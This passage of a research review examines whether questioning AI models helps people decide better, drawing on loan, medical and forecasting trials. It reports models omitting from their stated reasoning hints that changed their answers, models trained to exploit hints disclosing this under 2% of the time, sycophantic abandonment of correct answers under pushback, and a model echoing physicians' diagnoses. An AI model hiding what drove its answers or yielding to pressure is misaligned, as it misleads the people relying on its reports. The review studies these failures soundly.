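Everyone could see charts of how each feature affected the prediction. In a learning phase, participants predicted rentals for 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and received feedback after each one. During this phase, one group could question an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, while the other could consult a fixed set of written questions and answers about reading the charts. Both groups then made new predictions without assistance or feedback.

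Participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. The average error was 100.7 in the group with the assistant and 97.9 in the group with written guidance, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.64). The two groups also did about equally well on questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong. On the questions about where it went wrong, participants chose the right answer only about a third of the time, though guessing would have been right one time in six.

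People can correct a weak model, but the experiment can't show that either kind of assistance helped them do it. Every participant had one kind or the other, and they may have improved on the model because of the feedback or because they knew that few people cycle in strong winds. There was also no group that predicted rentals without the model, so the result may not be complementary performance.

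The pilot is also too small to show that conversation makes no difference. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals better to 15 worse with the assistant. People beat the model by only 21 rentals, so an advantage of 10 would be substantial. With about 20 people in each group, the assistant could easily have a useful effect even though the observed difference was small. Kruschel and colleagues nevertheless cite the small difference as a reason not to expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially.

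The researchers plan a full study that includes a group without assistance, a version with an opaque model, and a more realistic share of errors. It would also vary the feedback and the charts separately, which should show what helped people beat the model.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

The officer who subtracted the SHAP points read the list correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examines this kind of mistake and whether conversation corrects it.

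The researchers first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature varied. All nine used the shape of a feature's curve to judge how important it was to the current score. But the curve only shows the effect of changing the feature, and a feature with a steep curve may have contributed little to the current score. Four people made the reverse mistake. They used a SHAP list, which shows how much each feature contributed to the current score, to decide which way a feature should change.

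The researchers then let participants question an ordinary conversational assistant, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, but many of their misreadings persisted. After reading about feature importance, one person still wanted to use the curves to find it, because the curves also showed the effect of changes. The assistant had given the right information but had not pointed out that the earlier inference was wrong.

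Xuan and colleagues therefore built an assistant that compares each question with a written description of what the on-screen explanation can support. If that explanation can't answer the question, the assistant gives the reason and shows an explanation that can. If the officer asked about the decorator's corrected trading history, such an assistant would explain that the SHAP list only divides up his current score, then rerun the model with the new history.

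In an online experiment, 316 people saw either SHAP lists or curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group questioned an assistant that stated the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version, which also supplied a suitable explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the assistant. For six of these, the correct response was that the question couldn't be answered from the explanation.

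| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits and a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The table gives the share of those six questions that people recognised as unanswerable. The full assistant also made people better at the answerable questions, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of explanation, which suggests they hadn't just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Conversation can therefore correct misreadings if the designers prepare for them.

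The online study did not include the ordinary assistant, so the evidence that this assistant corrects people less well comes from the nine interviews. The study also measured only how well people understood explanations. A better understanding would change the officer's decision in a case like the decorator's, where she already knows that one of the inputs is wrong. It would help less if every input was correct but the model's prediction was still wrong.

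### Asking how often the model is wrong

None of the five kinds of question in the loan experiment covered the model's accuracy on similar applicants, which may be the most useful thing for a loan officer to know. Suppose an officer working alone is right on 70% of files, whatever the type of applicant. The model is right on 80% overall, but on only 55% of files from self-employed people with a short trading history. She should usually follow the model, but rely on her own judgement for these applicants. She could not learn this from a list of the model's reasons.

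TalkToModel can answer questions about where a model goes wrong by fitting a small decision tree to the model's errors. In the diabetes example, it found a group of 53 patients over 30, defined by their BMI, glucose and family history, for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. Because the model had only two possible predictions, a doctor would have been right more often about these patients by reversing its answer than by following it.

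She should be careful about doing the same with new patients. The tree searches for groups with many errors, so the high error rates it finds will be partly due to chance. Another group in the same answer had five errors among eight patients (62.5%). Even ignoring the search, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 24% to 91%.

The bank also faces the selective labels problem. It refuses most people who score above 55, so it has few outcomes to check the model on applicants like the decorator. Most of those outcomes come from cases where officers overrode the model, presumably for the applicants who looked safest. The recorded error rate for high scores would then make the model look worse than it is, and an officer who relied on that rate would override the model too often.

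## Do people decide better when they can converse with a language model?

Consulting a language model improved decisions in some trials, but none shows that being able to question it caused the improvement. Members of the public who described symptoms to a chatbot did no better than people who mostly searched the web. Doctors did better in several trials, particularly when the model received the whole case. Forecasters improved even with an assistant that researchers had prompted to give bad advice.

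In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 only explained a score from another program. A general chatbot gives the advice itself, and it has no information about the case except what the person types. Suppose the loan officer asks one whether to lend to the decorator. If she mentions his irregular income but forgets his two-year contract, she will get advice about a riskier borrower than he is, and nothing in the reply will show that the contract was left out.

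### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published the largest test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, they worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly Google.

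The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They named the condition less often, according to *Having AI at Your Fingertips Doesn't Mean Better Medical Choices*, an article on the lifestyle site mindbodygreen.

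The second row matters more for a patient's safety than the first, although the 60-point gap in the first row has attracted most of the attention. Someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the condition. The gap in the second row is only about 12 points, because the models were poor at choosing a course of action even with all the facts. A user who copied in the whole scenario and followed the model's advice exactly would have been right only slightly more than half the time.

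### Where the conversations went wrong

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. In about half, the user seemed to have made the mistake, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. One person wrote about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. With the missing details, it would probably have named gallstones, the correct answer.

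Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-written case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66. A model given a finished case doesn't have to work out which facts matter, because a doctor has already chosen them. The 94.9% figure therefore applies to a model working from a doctor's summary, which few patients have.

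The models also gave bad replies to users who had supplied important facts. Two participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One told GPT-4o that the headache was "terrible" and was advised to rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. Bean said that "very small words make very big differences", though this difference matters to doctors because a sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding. But the first participant had reported the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are alarming in themselves, and GPT-4o offered reassurance without asking how the headache had started. Bean thinks chatbots should ask such questions, so that users don't have to write a perfect description.

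Users could miss a good suggestion even when the chatbot made one. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and that users struggled to tell them apart. If a model lists both indigestion and gallstones as possible causes, the user has to choose between them with no more medical knowledge than before.

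Moderate losses at each step can produce a large gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of users give the model enough information, the model names the right condition for 90% of those users, and 60% of those who see the right condition choose it. About 38% would reach the right answer through the model (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6). A more knowledgeable model would improve only the middle figure, which is already the highest.

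The symptoms in the trial were made up, and people may describe their own pain differently. The models are also old. OpenAI told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the trial. More questions should help the models get missing facts, but may not fix their advice about what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT Health, tested without users, understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home.

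There is some evidence that a chatbot can be designed to draw out more of the facts. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an assistant that took people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health. Users of the structured assistant also more often reported feeling prepared and confident about what to ask. But they were surveyed right after the conversation, so this doesn't show whether the appointments led to better decisions.

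### Doctors with an ordinary chatbot

Doctors might get more out of the same models because they know which facts matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 physicians at the end of 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4.

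The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

These percentages are scores for the whole answer, not rates of correct diagnosis. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which answers came from the model awarded points for every part. Most of the points were for the list of diagnoses and the evidence, which gives an advantage to a model that writes long, complete answers. For the final diagnosis, the odds of a better answer were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4 as without it, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial doesn't show whether GPT-4 helped.

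The physicians gained little from a model that scored much higher than they did, perhaps because they prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested neither explanation. It also notes that the result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

A larger trial with doctors from the same three institutions and elsewhere in the United States did find a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to care for the patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored at least six points higher than those with conventional resources. Treatment questions often have several acceptable answers, and experts wrote scoring rules that gave credit for covering the relevant considerations. A physician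 can easily use a model as a checklist of such considerations without deciding whether its diagnosis is better than her own.

### A chatbot built for collaboration

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring system with a new group of 70 physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to produce its own diagnoses, compare them with the physician's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise both. A member of the research team also showed the physicians how to paste the entire case into the chat.

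One group of 27 physicians consulted the model from the start. The other group of 43 first answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and revised their answers after reading its reply.

| | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model consulted first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician answered first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |

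The first row gives medians and the other two give averages. Everett and colleagues report the model's own average as 90% in one place and 87% in another.

The second group scored 75% before seeing the model's reply and 82% after. The same physicians gave both sets of answers, so the rise may partly reflect a second chance to think about the case. To separate that effect from the model's, the researchers would have needed a group that reconsidered its answers without a model. The 85% is easier to interpret because it comes from different physicians, assigned at random. Even so, the second group may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew they could change them.

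Physicians in the two trials scored about the same without a model, and the models scored about the same alone. Yet Goh's physicians gained two of the 18 points that separated them from the model, while Everett's gained ten of a possible 12 to 15 when they consulted it first. The custom instructions may explain the difference, but so may pasting in the case, which ensured that the model had all the facts. Everett's participants were also more used to language models. Twenty-seven of the 70 used them at least weekly, compared with eight of the 50 in Goh's trial. A follow-up could test the effect of pasting by giving everyone the ordinary chatbot and showing only half of them how to paste in the case.

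When physicians consulted the model second, it often repeated their diagnoses. The researchers had tried to prevent this by instructing the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were in the same message. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14. When the model answered first, its list included all three of another physician's diagnoses for the same case in only one of 29. This looks like sycophancy, even though nobody had challenged the model. A physician who saw her own ideas repeated could easily have mistaken them for independent support.

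On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who consulted the model first scored about nine points higher than those who consulted it second. The model's second opinion still raised this part of the score more often than it lowered it (52 cases versus 12).

### Newer trials and ordinary clinics

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of these trials used written cases. On such cases, a model can greatly help people with little experience. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, the top diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of answers with a language model and 32.4% without one. The gap was widest for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3% of students with a model chose and no student in the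 control group did. Once a model names the disease, a student who would never have thought of it can look it up and compare the description with the case, so the model may help her before she asks any follow-up questions.

The largest trial in working clinics did not involve conversation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an assistant. The assistant used GPT-4o to check the officers' electronic notes in the background (Michigan Public, 2026), so they did not have to think of a question or decide when to ask it.

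According to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), the assistant improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. This is weak evidence that better decisions don't help patients, because with roughly 100 failures in each group, a 10% improvement would have meant only about ten fewer failures, a difference chance could easily produce. epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients.

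An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the assistant. It was a quality-improvement study, so the randomised trial is the stronger test of cause and effect. According to OpenAI, the clinics' first version of the assistant was closer to conversation, and clinicians could ask it for a second opinion whenever they wanted one. The clinics reviewed 100 of its replies and found many that were helpful and none that were harmful, but concluded that they needed more clinicians to use it. The later version checked notes without waiting for a request.

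*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot assisted before patients saw a specialist. The researchers worried that specialists would copy its assessments, so they tested whether a computer could distinguish notes by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The computer did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are reassuring about over-reliance, but they also give no sign that the chatbot improved those decisions, since the notes should have differed if it had often led specialists to a different diagnosis.

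### What happens when the advice is deliberately bad?

Researchers can also give everyone a model and vary the quality of its advice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out such a trial for physicians using ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the trial compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with others who receive error-free ones. All have had AI training and can choose whether to use the model. The difference between the groups measures how much wrong advice worsens the decisions of people who know about the technology and are free to ignore it. It can't show whether they would decide better without a model, because both groups have one.

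In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) applied a similar design to forecasting. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to predict six numbers for the end of the year. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like an unusually accurate human forecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group could consult DaVinci-003, an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

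Both GPT-4-Turbo assistants reduced average error compared with the control group, the good one by 24% and the biased one by 28%. The difference between these reductions was not significant, although the good assistant's own forecast was closer to the truth on every question.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | People's error: control | People's error: good assistant | People's error: biased assistant |
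|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
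| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The last three columns measure error relative to how widely the control group's errors varied on the same question, so lower is better. They use a different scale from the assistants' own forecasts, so the table can't show whether people did better than the assistants alone.

Schoenegger and colleagues argue that something other than the accuracy of the advice must have helped. They suggest that people benefited from discussing numbers and uncertainty with the assistant, and from the extra thought this prompted. If they are right, this would be rare evidence that conversation itself helps people decide better.

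A simpler explanation is that the model's figures themselves helped users. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and a guess can easily be ten times too high or too low, so even a forecast that is 46% too high would help them a great deal. The control group's model gave no figures, so its users lacked this help as well as a good discussion.

The results for individual questions partly support this explanation. The biased assistant's forecast of sea arrivals was nearly six times the true number, and its users did about as well as the control group, while the good assistant halved the error. On the exchange rate, users of the biased assistant did slightly worse than the control group. If discussion helped regardless of the advice, users of the biased assistant should have done better than the control group on both questions. The flights question fits less well, because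 people did best with the biased assistant even though the good assistant's forecast was almost exactly right.

The Bitcoin question largely explains why the two assistants seemed equally useful. Many people in the other two groups gave figures that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. When this question was excluded, the good assistant reduced average error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs repeating. They also had no group without a model, so the experiment can't show that either assistant was better than none.

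### Separating the answer from the conversation

A person who consults a chatbot gets an answer and can also question it. Measuring the two benefits separately takes three groups, who work on the same cases with no model, with the model's answer only, or with the same answer and a chance to discuss it. If *D* is the average decision quality in a group, then

benefit of the answer = *D*(answer only) − *D*(no model)

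benefit of questioning = *D*(answer and conversation) − *D*(answer only)

Bean's trial and both of the GPT-4 trials with physicians compared having a chatbot with not having one, so they measured only the combined effect of the advice and the conversation. The Kenyan trial comes close to measuring the effect of advice alone, and decision quality improved, which shows that advice can help without a conversation. Schoenegger and colleagues varied the quality of the advice, which shows how much the content matters but not what the discussion adds.

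In the study by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the 43 physicians who answered first sent the model nothing beyond the case and their own answers. All 14 changed something after reading its reply, so the reply had an effect without follow-up questions. But these physicians chose not to ask any, and may have differed from those who did. The researchers could have tested the value of questioning by closing the chat after the first reply for a random half of the group.

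The loan experiment by He and colleagues did include an answer-only group. Compared with that group, people who could question GPT-4 followed more of both the right and the wrong recommendations. A chatbot that can defend or withdraw its own answer might have a different effect. To find out, researchers could show all participants the same first replies, some of them wrong, and let only half continue the conversation. They could then compare *r* and *w* between the two halves.

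In studies of patients, researchers also have to account for the facts that users leave out. Bean and colleagues could have shown some participants a model's reply to the full scenario, so that they didn't have to describe any symptoms. If those participants had done much better than the ones who chatted, the main problem would have been getting the facts to the model. If they had still chosen badly, the main problem would have been telling good advice from bad, which more follow-up questions from the chatbot would not have solved.

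## Are a model's answers about its own output true?

Questioning a model tells a loan officer something useful only if the answers differ depending on whether the model is right, and often they barely differ. Some heat maps meant to explain a model hardly change when researchers scramble that model. Language models frequently omit from their stated reasoning something that changed their answer. When a user objects, some drop correct answers at least as readily as wrong ones. Even an accurate answer may only repeat evidence the officer already had.

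### Heat maps that ignore the model

Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and reruns the model for each one, so its heat maps depend on what the model does. Many other methods start from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and some then process the gradients into a cleaner picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the finished maps still depended on the model.

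In the first test, the researchers took a trained image-recognition network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains why the network recognised a bird should have changed a great deal as the weights were replaced.

In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new copy of the network. The copy memorised the shuffled labels but could only guess the labels of new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be showing what that network learned about telling things apart.

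Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. Two other methods had mixed results. Their maps still showed the bird's outline, but the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, no longer matched those in the original maps.

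The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A radiologist might well trust a map that follows the border of a lung, but the map could look the same if the model had learned nothing about lungs.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a map can change with the model and still be wrong about what mattered. The ranking of methods may also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. This makes it harder to say which method is best, but it doesn't make a plausible-looking map better evidence.

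Two teams cited by Adebayo and colleagues showed that people can also manipulate attributions on purpose, so a lender might in principle hide its model's use of a forbidden feature.

The bank could try the first test on its own software by scrambling the model and checking whether the decorator's list of reasons changes. If "irregular income" stays at the top, the officer should ignore the list.

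### Hints that go unmentioned

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which looks like a direct record of how it reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning leaves out things that changed the answer. Young repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* (2026) with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The experiment has four steps.

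1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. He asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say C. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, or that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation.
3. He keeps only the cases in which the answer changes to C. The hint is the only difference between the two questions, so it very probably caused the change.
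4. He checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share of cases in which it does is the faithfulness rate.

Young reports that, in tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models were released in 2025. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an officer can't take length as a sign of completeness. Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for exploiting hints. The models then used the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

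Young found higher rates. Hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those he tried to influence, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained very little of the variation.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The bank's loan files are unlikely to contain a stolen answer key, but they could easily contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier refusal, which are closer to the hints that models acknowledged less often.

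Newer models may have improved, but these figures don't establish it, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 39% in the first study and 74.8% in Young's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that his standard for acknowledgement was looser. The standard makes a large difference. For the professor hint, his main method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, and gave 53.9%. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3%. Most models evidently mentioned the professor, but many did not make clear that his opinion had decided the answer.

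Whether the officer sees the reasoning trace or only the final answer also matters. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. That may be too strong, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning.

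Someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint, and with some current models the answer is all a reader can see. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* and received its reasoning in encrypted form.

### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

The usual reply is that a model's reasoning can be worth reading even if it leaves things out. Young credits Baker and colleagues with distinguishing reasoning that exactly mirrors a model's computation from reasoning that only correlates with the behaviour people want to detect. The second is a much weaker requirement, and it may be enough to catch a problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also cites a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The post's title defends this position.

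The reasoning is more useful the more often it mentions a real influence. Suppose the decorator's file contains a note that the branch manager has doubts about him, and that notes like this wrongly change the model's advice on 20% of files. For simplicity, assume that the model never mentions a note that made no difference. If the officer reads only the final answer, and answers mention a real influence 28.6% of the time, finding no mention of the note lowers the chance that it changed the advice from 20% to 15%. If she reads the reasoning, and it mentions a real influence 87.5% of the time, the chance falls to 3%. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a real influence 25% of the time, and at that rate the chance would fall only to 16%.

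So the reply is right about some models and wrong about others, and a bank would have to test its own. It could add irrelevant notes to a sample of old files, see which notes change the model's advice, and count how often the model's reasoning mentions those notes. The rate might differ for other influences. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

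Another test is whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young also describes, cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same when a step is wrong, that step probably did not produce it. They found that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

The officer can also treat the reasoning as an argument instead of an account of how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning includes a claim that the decorator missed three payments in March, she can check the March statements. The claim is useful if it is true, even if something else produced the recommendation. But she won't find the branch manager's influence this way, and people tend to follow fluent explanations without checking them.

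### Asking "are you sure?"

An officer who doubts an answer has an obvious follow-up question, which is whether the model is sure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early test by Laban and colleagues (2023), in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked this.

That figure doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which the model gives up a correct answer although the user has supplied no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. The paper warns that efforts to reduce unsupported yielding can also reduce rational updating. A model that ignores the officer's objections might then also ignore the decorator's new contract, which would make it no use to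 her.

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 tests on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including several released in 2026. They showed each model a question, its earlier answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted only the pushback. The control is necessary because models sometimes change their answers when asked again without any pushback. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time.

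On moral questions, where the researchers assumed no correct answer, the effect of pushback depended heavily on its type. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often after the mild question (22 points above the control) than after the opinion (13 points). Neither type of pushback moved Claude Opus 5's verdicts. A bank therefore can't use a single sycophancy score to predict how a model will respond to the bank's officers.

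Models were also much easier to sway on close questions. Claude Sonnet 5's answers shifted by about 25 points overall in response to the opposing opinion, but by 92 points on the ten questions where its answers had varied most. An officer is most likely to challenge the model on close cases, which is also where it is most likely to change its answer.

### When is a change of answer informative?

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems to see whether changes were corrections. Each problem described a small program that updated two counters over several rounds, and the task was to determine whether one counter ended above a certain number.

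Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded well to pushback. It gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by about 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 65 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. It usually redid the calculation. Its replies showed numerical working 15% of the time in the control, but 70% to 91% of the time under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. Of its replies under pressure that showed no working, 98% changed the answer.

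Visible working can also mislead. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a full calculation containing one mistake, presented as the model's own earlier work. Challenging the wrong answer had less effect than when the model saw only the wrong result, by 29 points under one form of challenge and 41 under the other. The model still corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned a sound one in only 6% and 4%.

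These rates show what the officer could learn from a challenge. Suppose a model is right on 80% of files and every question has two possible answers. The first row below uses Sonnet 4.6's rates of 57% and 6%, and the other two use invented rates.

| Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Chance the first answer was wrong, if the model changes it | Chance the first answer was wrong, if the model keeps it | Accuracy of the second answer |
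|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6% | 70% | 10% | 87% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| 55% | 70% | 16% | 27% | 35% |

In the first row, the officer learns something whether the model changes its answer or keeps it. In the second, she learns nothing, because the model changes right and wrong answers equally often. In the third, the model's replies mislead her if she trusts them, because a change makes it slightly more likely that the first answer was right.

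More generally, let *g* be the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, *b* the share of right answers that it spoils, and *a* the model's initial accuracy. The second answer is more likely to be right than the first, in cases where the two differ, only if

(1 − *a*) · *g* > *a* · *b*

At 80% accuracy, *g* has to be more than four times *b*, and Sonnet 4.6's ratio of 9.5 was well above that. But if the model is right on 95% of files, the ratio has to exceed 19. At 9.5, two-thirds of the changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the officer should usually keep the first answer. She should still check the file when the answer changes, because a change raises the chance that the first answer was wrong from 5% to about 33%.

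The ratio is probably worse for loan decisions than for arithmetic, because a model can find a mistake in a sum by redoing it but can't recalculate whether the decorator will repay. The bank could measure *g* and *b* on old loans with known outcomes, using the objections its officers actually raise. It should also repeat the same questions without an objection, so that it doesn't mistake the model's ordinary inconsistency for a reaction to the challenge.

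### Agreement that adds no evidence

A model can be honest and resist pressure, but its agreement may add little evidence. Suppose the officer starts out thinking the decorator is as likely to default as to repay. She reads his accounts and decides that the odds of default are three to one, a 75% chance. The model was given the same accounts and also puts the odds at three to one. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she multiplies the odds and gets nine to one, or 90%. But she has counted the accounts twice, and the right figure is still 75%.

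Counting the accounts twice can change her decision. Suppose she then learns of the two-year contract, which on its own would make the odds four to one in favour of repayment. If she had counted the accounts once, the contract would outweigh them and she would lend. Because she counted them twice, it doesn't, and she refuses. She may also be so confident after the model's output agrees with her that she never asks about a contract.

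Economists call this correlation neglect. It is central to a framework that MIT announced on 30 November 2026, according to Sky News Arabia. The technical account is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They define the overlap, λ, as the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. They express each side's evidence as the logarithm of its odds, which turns multiplying odds into adding. Someone who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

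ℓ = ℓ_H + β · ℓ_A

Here ℓ_H is the person's evidence, ℓ_A is the model's, and β is the weight she gives the model's evidence, with 1 meaning full weight. When the two are equally well informed, the correct rule gives each a weight of 1/(1 + λ). She should therefore add the two together if their evidence doesn't overlap (λ = 0) and average them if it overlaps completely (λ = 1), in which case agreement leaves her as confident as before.

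Kong and colleagues show that for someone who ignores the overlap, a weak model can do more harm than good if

λ > 1 − β/2

If the person gives the model full weight, this can happen once they share more than half of its evidence. Giving the model less weight reduces the risk, so some distrust can protect people who double-count. But they also gain less from a strong model, and the model working alone starts to outperform them sooner.

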